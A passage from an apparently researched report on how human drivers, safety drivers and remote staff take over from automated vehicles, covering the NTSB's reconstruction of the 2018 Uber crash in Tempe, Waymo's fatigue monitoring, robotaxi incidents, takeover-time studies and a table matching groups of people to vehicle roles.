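FMCSA notes that American commercial drivers face stricter limits than motorists on what they may do at the wheel, from both the regulator and their employers. Judging by the meta-analysis, a rule against holding a phone could shorten takeovers more than years of experience would, but it applies only at work. A trucker off duty in a Level 3 car can read like anyone else.

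Finally, professionals may try harder because they could lose their licence and their living after a serious crash. This motive should be strongest when an employer is checking, and may be unusually strong in an experiment. But trying harder can't make up for a poor understanding of the system. FMCSA cites earlier research in which some commercial drivers did not understand their vehicles' automated functions, and either relied on them too much or never used them.

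### A fair comparison

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to put different kinds of driver in the same vehicle. A car is the practical choice, since truck drivers can drive cars but most motorists can't drive trucks. Four groups, matched for age and sex, would take part:

| Group | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Truck drivers with years of experience | Whether professionals do better at all |
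| Newly qualified truck drivers | How much comes from selection and training before the mileage builds up |
| Motorists who drive as far as the truck drivers, such as travelling salespeople | How much comes from mileage alone |
| Motorists with average mileage | The ordinary driver, for comparison |

Half of each group would follow an employer's rules, which would ban phones and require a camera that somebody checks. The others could do as they liked. After an hour or more of automated driving, each person would meet one unexpected emergency. Some would get a takeover request five seconds before the hazard, and some would get no warning. Others would meet the same hazard while driving by hand, which would show whether professionals are better at taking over or just better at driving. Another group of experienced truck drivers would do the test in a truck, to measure the effect of the vehicle.

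The main result would be the share of people in each group who crashed, counting anyone who never responded. In *Highly automated driving*, 44 per cent had a collision. If average motorists crashed at that rate and truck drivers at 30 per cent, researchers would need about 190 people in each group, rather than the 20 or so Zhang had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

The full design would need well over a thousand people, and truck drivers' time is expensive. The American regulator set aside about $1.6 million to study 100 of them. A sensible first step would be a study of about 380 people that compares just two groups, experienced truck drivers and motorists who drive as far, all in the same car, under the same rules and with the same five-second warning. If the truck drivers crashed just as often, employers would have little reason to prefer them to other high-mileage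 drivers.

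## How paid safety drivers have performed on public roads

Employers can supervise the people they hire to watch test cars, and the record of these safety drivers on public roads should show whether supervision keeps them ready to take over. Most of that record is patchy, but American investigators reconstructed one failure almost second by second.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing a modified Volvo XC90 on an 18-kilometre loop of streets in Tempe, Arizona. The car was doing about 70 km/h, with one operator on board, when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road in front of it, outside a crosswalk. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

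| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar, 107 metres ahead, and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
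| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, can no longer steer round her, and holds back the brakes | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel, at 63 km/h |

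The operator first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The woman died at the scene.

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber's design then delayed the braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or very abruptly, the car did nothing for one second. Uber intended the delay to let false alarms clear and give the operator time to act, but the car gave no warning when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gently rather than braking hard to soften the impact. The operator therefore had no warning of the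 failure until the last fifth of a second before impact.

Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. In the simulations, its braking avoided the collision in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

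### Where the operator was looking

The operator's account was streaming a television show to her phone throughout the trip. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console 34 per cent of the time. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show no such use.

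NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to respond. The lower figure assumes that the operator noticed the woman only after coming out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, and so had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds. The 1.9-second limit is cautious, because it seems to subtract from the 3.9 seconds the full 2.1 seconds needed to stop. By the formula given earlier, a car 74 metres away at that speed could start braking as late as 2.6 seconds after the bend and still stop in time.

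The meta-analysis described earlier suggests that a supervising driver needs about 2.2 seconds in an urgent case without a takeover request. Most operators who were watching the road would therefore probably have stopped in time or hit the woman at a much lower speed, though one who reacted slowly might not have. But Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. Even an attentive operator might have waited to see whether the car would brake, as some drivers did on the Swedish test track.

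### What the employer did and did not do

Poor preparation does not explain the crash. The NTSB ruled out the operator's licensing, driving experience and knowledge of the system as factors, and found no evidence of fatigue. She had completed a three-week course that included closed-track practice with motorised pedestrian dummies. She had then driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

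Uber's supervision was much weaker than its training. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to take notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet made note-taking easier and it could run more cars that way. That person had more to do, and nobody else was in the car to notice if they used a phone.

The cars had cameras facing the operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the recordings they did review showed 18 operators breaking the phone rules. They retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, so her clean disciplinary record is weak evidence of how she worked.

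NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's drug-impaired decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. NTSB's findings identify causes and do not assign blame.

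It also described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation. Misconduct may be the better word, since streaming a television show is more deliberate than letting one's mind wander. But the 18 earlier cases show that Uber could have expected such behavior. A phone ban and the threat of dismissal did not keep these operators attentive when they were unlikely to be caught.

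When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but they were getting an easy test, because the cars were then restricted to 40 km/h on a loop of about 1.6 kilometres.

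### Counting the interventions that worked

When a safety driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, the only record may be an entry in the company's log. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's fleet had completed its test loop there about 50,000 times, or roughly 900,000 kilometres, and operators said they encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Nearly all of those encounters ended safely, but nobody has published how often that was because the operator intervened.

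Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the remaining four, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control and steered away in time to avoid a head-on collision. The event still counts as a crash because the test car hit a parked car.

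Companies' counts of disengagements, the moments when a car switches from automated to manual driving, are a poor measure of how well safety drivers perform. California used to require test companies to report them, but dropped the requirement in new rules approved on 28 April 2026 (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The California DMV, the state's motor vehicle department, explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports gave no "meaningful safety insights" because they mixed routine and precautionary interventions with serious ones. A company whose drivers took over at the slightest doubt could look worse than one whose drivers took over too late. The counts also left out hazards that the driver never noticed, unless the car disengaged itself.

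Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. Industry groups asked for this narrower measure, which should exclude many trivial events but might also exclude some of the most important ones. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the Tempe crash, although it misjudged the pedestrian for more than four seconds. A takeover after a similar error might go unreported if the company doesn't treat a bad prediction as a malfunction.

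Reaction-time data have similar gaps, as the Tempe trip shows. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car announced that it was disengaging, and the operator took over three seconds later. A study of takeover requests would have recorded an ordinary response time for a driver who later failed to notice a pedestrian in time. Her reaction time in the crash itself depends on the starting event. She began to steer 5.6 seconds after the system first detected the pedestrian, 1.2 seconds after it recognised an emergency and 0.2 seconds after the alarm. Published times from different companies are comparable only if they are measured from the same event. Like the averages from experiments, they also leave out everyone who did not respond.

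*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) analysed American crash reports from July 2021 to June 2025 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Its percentages for light vehicles imply about 400 crashes with a safety driver on board. The automation was still driving at impact in about 270 of these, and the safety driver had intentionally switched it off before impact in about 90.

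In many of the 270 crashes, another vehicle hit a stationary test car and the safety driver could have done nothing useful, so the total doesn't measure how often safety drivers failed to act. Intervening didn't always prevent a crash. In one case, another driver was reversing towards a test car in a car park. The safety driver took over and backed away, but the other driver kept coming and hit the test car.

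Espeland's figures for sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction suggest that intervening may carry a risk. The test car struck the other vehicle in one of 30 such crashes when the automation was on and a safety driver was present, and in eight of 24 when the safety driver had switched the automation off. Some safety drivers may have swerved into a neighbouring vehicle, or they may have taken over only when the two were already about to touch. The reports don't include crashes that safety drivers prevented, so they can't show whether intervening helped on average.

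### Waymo's attempt to keep people awake

Waymo has published a much more elaborate system for supervising its safety drivers than Uber had in Tempe. Favaro and colleagues described the system, which covers drivers employed by partner companies, in 2022. Its premise is that even well-trained people will get tired, and that their alertness can fall before they feel sleepy.

Preventing fatigue starts with training about sleep and shift patterns that allow proper rest. Safety drivers rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale when they start or resume work. If they score six or above, they should consider an extra break and then rate themselves again. Favaro and colleagues advise employers not to use these ratings to judge performance, because people would claim to be more alert than they were.

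On the road, a camera tracks the driver's eyes and head. If it detects fatigue, it can sound a tone, vibrate the seat and flash a light, while sending live video to several people who independently rate the driver on a five-level scale. One sign of the fourth level is closing the eyes for two seconds or more. In two seconds, a car at 70 km/h travels nearly 40 metres. The raters also check every driver occasionally, and they should not know whether the camera has flagged the person they are watching.

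The system also gives drivers small tasks when they have had little to do for a while. A task might be to answer a question about the driving conditions by pressing a button on the steering wheel. If the driver misses one task, another may follow, and a second miss may lead to a call from support staff, live video monitoring or an alarm. Drivers can ignore any task if they need to concentrate on the road. Each task helps only briefly, so the system has to keep giving them, and it may give more to drivers who have missed some recently.

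A supervisor calls any driver who receives a high fatigue rating, and should act on one rater's warning without waiting for the others to confirm it. The supervisor may suggest a break with exercise, conversation or even singing. In serious cases, somebody collects the driver and the car. If the problem keeps coming back, the employer may review the driver's shifts, provide more training or stop them from operating automated cars.

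Waymo has less confidence than the NTSB in putting a second person in the car. A colleague in the passenger seat can't see the driver's face properly and may be busy with other work. Waymo's staff also found that people were reluctant to report a friend, relied on each other to spot fatigue and timed their breaks to suit their partner. The NTSB regards the second person as another observer who also reminds the driver to do the job. Both views could be right, since a driver can probably hide drowsiness from a colleague more easily than they can hide watching a television show.

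Favaro and colleagues mainly address fatigue and other unintended lapses, although the human raters may also flag phone use. They publish no figures on how often drivers become drowsy, how well the raters agree or whether drivers now miss fewer hazards. They write that more than ten years of testing convinced them that monitoring alone was not enough, but they do not publish that evidence. Much of the framework consists of recommendations, so Waymo's practice may differ from them.

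### Robotaxis with an employee on board

Some companies now carry members of the public in cars that an employee still supervises. Avride and Uber launched such a service in downtown Dallas on 3 December 2025, according to The Next Web. Five months later, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride's driving system after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury.

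In all 16 Avride crashes described in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the automation was driving and an operator was in the driver's seat. Videos show the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped or slow-moving traffic and hitting stationary objects. In some of the crashes, other drivers turned into the robotaxis. Only one crash report mentions the operator trying to intervene (Jones, 2026, *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*), though operators may have tried in other crashes without the reports mentioning it. When NHTSA opened the case, it criticised the automation but made no finding about the operators.

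When Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August 2026, it wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that the cars could move sideways with little warning, leaving the operator "inadequate time to intervene effectively". That is plausible for a car that suddenly steers into the next lane, since even an attentive driver needs a second or two to respond. But the recall covers only sideways movements, and a lack of time less obviously explains hitting a stationary object, which an operator may be able to see from a distance. Avride also has an interest in blaming software that it has already fixed.

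Avride changed the software to restrict lane changes, and has since added an alert that warns the operator of a possible collision during a sideways move. The alert should help if it comes early enough, because the operator will no longer have to spot every such error unaided. As of August 2026, all of Avride's cars on public roads still had an operator on board.

Tesla started removing the monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 19 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data with a monitor in the front seat. Two caused injuries, and one of those put somebody in hospital. The newsletter does not give the distance these cars covered or describe what the monitors did, so the count cannot show how well the monitors performed.

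It can be hard to tell who was driving in a crash. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which an employee was driving the robotaxi remotely, two of them before Tesla began removing the monitors. Tesla reported the automation as engaged in all five, so anyone relying on that entry alone would attribute a remote driver's crash to the software, or perhaps to a monitor who was not in control.

### When the car gets better

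Bainbridge's irony applies to safety drivers too, because they have less to do as the software improves. Favaro and colleagues therefore question industry guidance suggesting that drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training than drivers of early ones. A late-stage prototype may take less skill to handle, but staying alert in it is probably harder.

The number of crashes depends on how often the car makes a dangerous mistake and how often the safety driver misses it. Suppose a car makes one such mistake every 1,000 kilometres and the safety driver misses one in 20. The car would crash once every 20,000 kilometres. If engineers made the mistakes ten times rarer but the driver became bored and missed one in five, it would crash once every 50,000 kilometres, so crashes would be only two and a half times rarer. If the driver missed half the mistakes, the car would crash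 as often as it did before the improvement.

These miss rates are invented because nobody has published real ones. Measuring them also gets harder as the car improves. As with missed takeovers, a perfect record is weak evidence unless it covers many events. Fredly reports that California requires 50,000 miles (about 80,000 kilometres) of testing at each phase for light vehicles. The table shows what we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence from a perfect record over that distance.

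| The safety driver must prevent a crash once every | Such events in 80,000 km | Highest miss rate consistent with a perfect record | Distance needed, without a miss, to show fewer than 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 80 | 4% | 300,000 km |
| 10,000 km | 8 | 31% | 3 million km |
| 100,000 km | Fewer than 1 | Almost any | 30 million km |

These distances apply to a whole fleet. One person driving 90,000 kilometres a year would need about 33 years to cover three million, and the car would have changed many times by then.

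A company would also have to count misses that ended harmlessly, for example because the pedestrian stepped back. Reviewers could search the recordings for hazards without knowing whether the safety driver had responded, then compare their list with the driver's gaze and actions. This would produce many more events than counting crashes, though the reviewers would have to judge which ones needed a human to intervene. Waymo's small tasks provide even more data, several times a shift, but a driver who answers a question on time might still not notice a woman crossing the road in the dark.

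## Vehicle designs suited to different groups of drivers

Measuring how often a person misses a rare hazard is very hard, but engineers can change how much depends on that person. They can keep the driver busy enough to stay ready, adjust the warning to the individual, relieve the driver of urgent tasks, or build a vehicle that needs no human fallback. These designs suit different people because they require different levels of reaction speed, attention and skill.

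### Leaving the driver something to do

A Level 3 car could hand back some of the easy driving to keep its user in practice. Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues tested this in a BMW simulator in *Keeping the driver in the loop in conditionally automated driving* (2021). They recruited 140 BMW employees but could analyse only 88, mainly because of software errors. During a 13-minute drive at 130 km/h, participants watched a stream of letters and pressed a button whenever a number appeared. Some saw the letters on the windscreen, in line with the road, and others on a tablet near the gear lever. About half of each group also had to take over four times in ordinary traffic and drive for at least 30 seconds. For the rest, the car did all the driving. Everyone then came round a bend to find two crashed vehicles 4.8 seconds ahead.

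People who had both the windscreen display and the periods of manual driving switched off the automation 0.55 seconds sooner than people who had neither, a difference of 20 metres at 130 km/h. Their steering also varied 37 per cent less. The display and the manual driving each had a small effect when the researchers pooled the groups, but neither alone was clearly better than having neither. Eight people crashed, in roughly equal numbers across the four groups, so there is no sign yet that the design prevents crashes.

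Frequent takeover requests may also teach drivers to ignore the alarm. The team therefore tried a gentler way of involving them, described in *Keeping the driver in the loop through semi-automated or manual lane changes* (Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues, 2021). Eighty-five BMW employees each made three simulated trips of about 12 minutes at 100 km/h, with a quiz to play on a tablet. Each trip included four lane changes. On one trip, the car made them by itself. On another, the driver held the wheel and pressed the indicator, and the car then changed lanes under the driver's supervision. On the third, the driver switched off the automation and changed lanes by hand. At the end of each trip, the vehicle in front braked hard behind a crash, leaving the driver 4.7 seconds to respond.

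| Average | Car changed lanes | Car and driver shared the task | Driver changed lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start braking | 1.81 s | 1.94 s | 1.66 s |
| Time to reach hardest braking | 2.96 s | 2.64 s | 2.49 s |
| Variation in steering angle | 14.1° | 9.7° | 10.0° |
| Share of time looking at the quiz | 62% | 56% | 55% |
| Satisfaction (−2 to +2) | 1.26 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Usefulness (−2 to +2) | 1.38 | 0.81 | 0.40 |

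Drivers who had made their own lane changes reached their hardest braking about half a second sooner than those who had let the car make them, and any who swerved did so more smoothly. But both groups came about equally close to a collision. All the drivers had met the same crash scene in practice and on each earlier trip, so by the end it probably no longer surprised them.

One drawback of sharing the lane change was that drivers started braking later than they did after manual changes. Dillmann and colleagues suspect that the drivers were unsure how the system would react. If so, the problem resembles the one on the Swedish test track, where some drivers waited for the car to brake. It may be better for the driver to perform the whole manoeuvre than to share it with the system.

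The two experiments seem to give conflicting results on how much convenience drivers lose. In the first, having to take over four times in 13 minutes did not clearly lower people's ratings. In the second, participants liked the car less the more they had to do. This is probably because each participant in the first experiment tried only one version of the car and had nothing to compare it with. Buyers who are offered automatic lane changes will probably choose them.

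This design best suits people who already drive well and want to stay in practice. It is a poor fit for those who want to watch films while the car drives on the motorway. Every participant in the first experiment had driven at least 50,000 kilometres, and every participant in the second at least 70,000, so the results may not apply to new drivers, who have less skill to maintain.

### Setting the warning to suit the person

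Another approach lets the user disengage but tries to work out how long that person will need to return. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, proposes a simple sum:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver's first real input. A driver with a demanding task in heavy traffic would get an earlier request to take over than one already watching an empty road.

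The difficult part is predicting how long a driver will need to take over. Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, review several attempts. Some researchers used cameras and sensors to record how long a driver's eyes had been on the road, hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals. Others used gaze, heart rate and the skin's electrical response to stress. One model classified takeovers as lasting under three seconds, three to seven, or over seven, and was right 93 per cent of the time. But those classes are so wide that the middle one includes both a driver who needs 3.1 seconds and one who needs 6.9.

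Liang and colleagues tried to predict the actual number of seconds, using 479 takeovers from the simulator experiment on awareness and spare capacity described earlier. They had 13 facts about each driver, such as age, mileage, driving skill and trust in automation. To measure spare capacity, they took each driver's rating of their own ability and subtracted their rating of how demanding the takeover was.

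| Information used | Average error | Variation in takeover time explained |
|---|---|---|
| 13 driver characteristics | 1.00 s | 1% |
| Spare capacity | 0.94 s | 13% |
| Both | 0.94 s | 14% |

Traits such as age and driving experience were almost useless for predicting how long drivers would take to resume control. Carmakers therefore have little reason to give young or experienced drivers a shorter warning. The driver's state at that moment seems to matter more, though it also left most of the variation unexplained.

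A real car could not use this measure directly, because drivers rated their spare capacity after each takeover and the car would need its estimate beforehand. In Liang's thesis, adding measures of awareness and gaze reduced the average error to 0.88 seconds. But some of these measures, such as how long drivers took to check a side mirror, also came from the takeover.

Liang based the buffer on the drivers' own preferences. Those who took over within three seconds wanted about 6.35 seconds afterwards, and slower drivers wanted about 5.30. The proposed rule adds one of these two figures to the predicted takeover time, so a driver predicted to take 2.9 seconds gets 9.25 seconds in all, while a slower one predicted to take 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. The thesis's concluding chapter puts the switch at two seconds instead, but the total still drops at that point. A smooth formula would be safer,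 such as the relationship in Liang's data, where the preferred budget was about 6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times the takeover time.

Liang also found that people drove most smoothly and felt most satisfied when they had five or six seconds left after taking over. However, everyone had seven seconds in total, so the people with that much time left were those who had taken over within two seconds. They may have been better drivers or had easier traffic, and might have done well with less time.

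The adaptive rule matched the drivers' preferred time budgets 13 per cent more closely than a fixed seven seconds did. But drivers had generally said that seven seconds was too short, so a fixed eight or nine might have matched as well as the adaptive rule. None of the drivers experienced a budget that changed from one takeover to the next.

An error in the predicted takeover time matters most when the driver is slower than predicted. Suppose a car at 100 km/h predicts a takeover time of 2.5 seconds and issues its request 8.85 seconds before it would reach a blocked lane. If the driver takes five seconds, 3.85 seconds remain, which is just enough to stop with moderate braking (4 m/s²). If the driver takes eight seconds, less than one second remains, and even hard braking would start too late. The error does less harm when the driver is faster than predicted, because the request only comes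 earlier than necessary.

The car should therefore plan for a slow response time, such as one that only one driver in a hundred would exceed, instead of the most likely one. It would still need to be able to stop by itself, because the prediction could be badly wrong for a driver who has fallen asleep.

Liang intends adaptive time budgets for problems that the car can predict, such as roadworks, bad weather or the end of the motorway section where automated driving is permitted, not for sudden emergencies. A car at 100 km/h can give nine seconds' notice only if it identifies the problem at least 250 metres ahead. Within those limits, the design could help ordinary drivers whose readiness varies a lot from trip to trip, but it doesn't help when the automation fails without alerting the driver.

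### Parking before the handover

Designers can also remove time pressure by planning handovers with at least a minute's notice, which suits most licence holders, including older people who want plenty of time.

A truck can take this further by parking before the driver returns to the wheel. FMCSA, the American truck and bus regulator, has commissioned a simulator study of this and three other ways of teaming people with Level 4 trucks. It describes the study in *Safety Impacts of Human-Automated Driving System (ADS) Team Driving Applications* (2024).

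| Team | What the people do |
|---|---|
| A driver and the automation in one truck | The driver handles depots and heavy traffic, then may rest in the sleeper while the automation drives |
| A driver in one truck, with a driverless truck following | The driver drives the first truck and checks on the second |
| A driver, the automation and a remote assistant | The driver and automation take turns, and the assistant advises the automation |
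| A remote driver and the automation, with nobody on board | The remote driver moves the truck at low speed, for example from a depot to the highway |

In the first arrangement, the driver parks, checks the system and switches it on. The truck never requires the driver to take over while it is moving. If it meets something it can't handle, it pulls onto the shoulder and stops. The driver can then return to the seat, taking several minutes if they have just woken up. The truck drivers in Zhang's simulator who took more than five seconds to respond after resting would have no difficulty with this handover.

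The third arrangement may leave the driver less room for error. In one of FMCSA's examples, the remote assistant arranges for the driver on board to take over before the truck reaches roadworks, after both have had a minimum time to check the situation. If the truck is moving during the handover, the driver again has a deadline, but with ample time to meet it.

About 80 commercial drivers are due to take part, 16 in each of the five jobs. Each session lasts 17 hours. The truck is moving for up to 14 of them, and the person and the automation swap after one or two hours. Participants take a three-minute reaction test before and after each spell of driving. The sessions are so long because FMCSA wants evidence on whether to exempt such teams from its limits on working hours. A truck that drives itself while its driver sleeps could travel much farther in a day than a driver alone is legally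 allowed to.

The regulator based the size of its study on reaction times of 0.78 and 0.91 seconds from earlier research on truck platoons, although how fast drivers react when they take over matters less here than whether they are alert enough for the next few hours. It calculated that 39 observations would be enough to detect that difference in reaction times, and expects to get them by counting several handovers from each driver. Handovers by the same person tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number from different people. Sixteen drivers per job may also be too few to show how often someone drives off while still drowsy.

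Breaks of an hour or two also can't show how well people would sleep in a moving truck overnight. These documents contain no findings because FMCSA wrote them before the sessions began.

This design suits truck drivers because it still uses their skill in depots and difficult traffic. It would also suit ordinary motorists if they could buy a car that could park itself in the same way. Neither group would have to wake up and steer within seconds.

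### Advising from a distance

The regulator's study separates two remote jobs that need different skills. A remote assistant gives the automation information or advice when it meets a situation it can't resolve, such as a confusing construction zone, but the automation keeps driving. A remote driver steers, brakes and watches for hazards over a communications link. FMCSA reports that industry experts would limit remote driving to low speeds, for example below 35 mph (56 km/h), especially in dense traffic.

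Everyone in the study must hold a commercial driving licence, including those in the remote jobs. This makes sense for a remote driver, who has to judge a truck's length and stopping distance without feeling it move. It is less clearly needed for an assistant, who mainly has to understand a scene from camera images and know what the automation can do with the advice. The study can't show whether people without a commercial licence could learn the assistant's job. Training for either role would need practice joining a situation partway through, since remote staff may see nothing of the trip until the truck needs help.

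Limits on working hours are also unsettled. The study treats remote staff as on duty whenever they are monitoring or controlling a truck. FMCSA's research questions include which limits should apply to them, how many trucks one assistant can safely monitor, and whether remote staff lose attention more or less often than drivers on board.

The answers probably depend on whether the assistant has to notice problems or only respond to them. An assistant who only responds to requests from trucks that have already stopped can take a proper break between requests, but one who has to watch six moving trucks for mistakes has the same problem as a safety driver, who watches only one.

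### Cars with no human fallback

Passengers in a Level 4 robotaxi do not need to be sober or able to drive. The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

A direct comparison would have been unfair, because companies had to report even small scrapes, while people don't report many of their crashes to the police. The researchers so read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They included doubtful cases, which raised Waymo's rate. This left 64 crashes in about 80 million kilometres of driverless travel, or 0.8 per million kilometres. Human drivers had 2.5 per million kilometres, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with an uncertainty range of 60 to 75 per cent.

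The researchers' judgements are subjective, but mistakes in them are unlikely to explain such a large gap. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 of these crashes, 139 more than the researchers counted. For mistakes to account for the difference, the researchers would have had to be wrong about nearly half of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they judged too minor to report.

Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was about the same in Austin, but the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

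Teoh and colleagues also report 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. Part of that difference arises because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so nobody inside could be hurt. Even if Waymo's injury crashes were doubled to allow for this, its rate would still be more than 60 per cent lower. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance, so it is too early to compare deaths.

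The study does not cover freeways, where most takeover experiments are set. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not adjust for this because nobody had published the distances travelled at each speed limit. Some of Waymo's advantage may therefore come from driving on slower streets.

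The result also applies to only one company, because the others have not published enough mileage to calculate a rate. Removing the driver does not make a car safe if the automation is not good enough. Cruise, a rival, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report before it stopped driverless operation in October 2023. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

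IIHS president David Harkey called Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). He added that the American reporting system could not yet keep track of a large expansion.

Comparing driverless cars with supervised ones would be more useful for choosing a design. Another 25 of Waymo's reportable crashes happened with a safety driver supervising, but Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate whether supervised cars crashed more or less often. Waymo also uses remote assistance, so people are still part of the system.

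### Matching people to roles

The times in this table come from different experiments and are measured from different events, so they are rough guides and not a ranking of the groups by speed.

| Group | Time needed | Evidence | Suitable role | Unsuitable role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence holders | At least 10 s after an absorbing task, and longer for some | Simulator tests in which 90% of the most distracted drivers had switched off the automation after 7–8 s | Level 3 user in a car that can stop by itself; planned handovers | Catching a silent failure while reading |
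| Trained users | Perhaps 0.8 s less | One experiment with 48 new drivers, tested straight after the course | Supervising at Level 2; Level 3 with the usual warning | Using a car that gives less warning because its driver is trained |
| Experienced motorists | About as long as new drivers, with steadier steering afterwards | Simulator comparisons | Level 3 user who keeps some of the driving | Supervising a nearly perfect car for hours |
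| Truck drivers | About 1 s when expecting a request; over 5 s after a tablet task or rest, without hurry | 20 drivers on a test track and 22 in a simulator | Driving the difficult parts, and taking over from a parked Level 4 truck | Urgent takeovers after resting |
| Paid safety drivers | About 2 s if they are watching the road | An estimate from the meta-analysis, with no published rate of missed hazards | Supervising test vehicles, with breaks and regular checks | Working alone with nobody checking |
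| Remote assistants | No fixed limit if the vehicle can wait safely | The job description in FMCSA's study plan | Advising a vehicle that can keep itself safe | Emergency steering or braking |
| Remote drivers | Uncertain | Industry advice to stay below 56 km/h | Moving vehicles slowly around depots and obstacles | Motorway emergencies |
| People who cannot or do not want to drive | None | Waymo's crash record on city streets | Passenger at Level 4 | Any fallback role |
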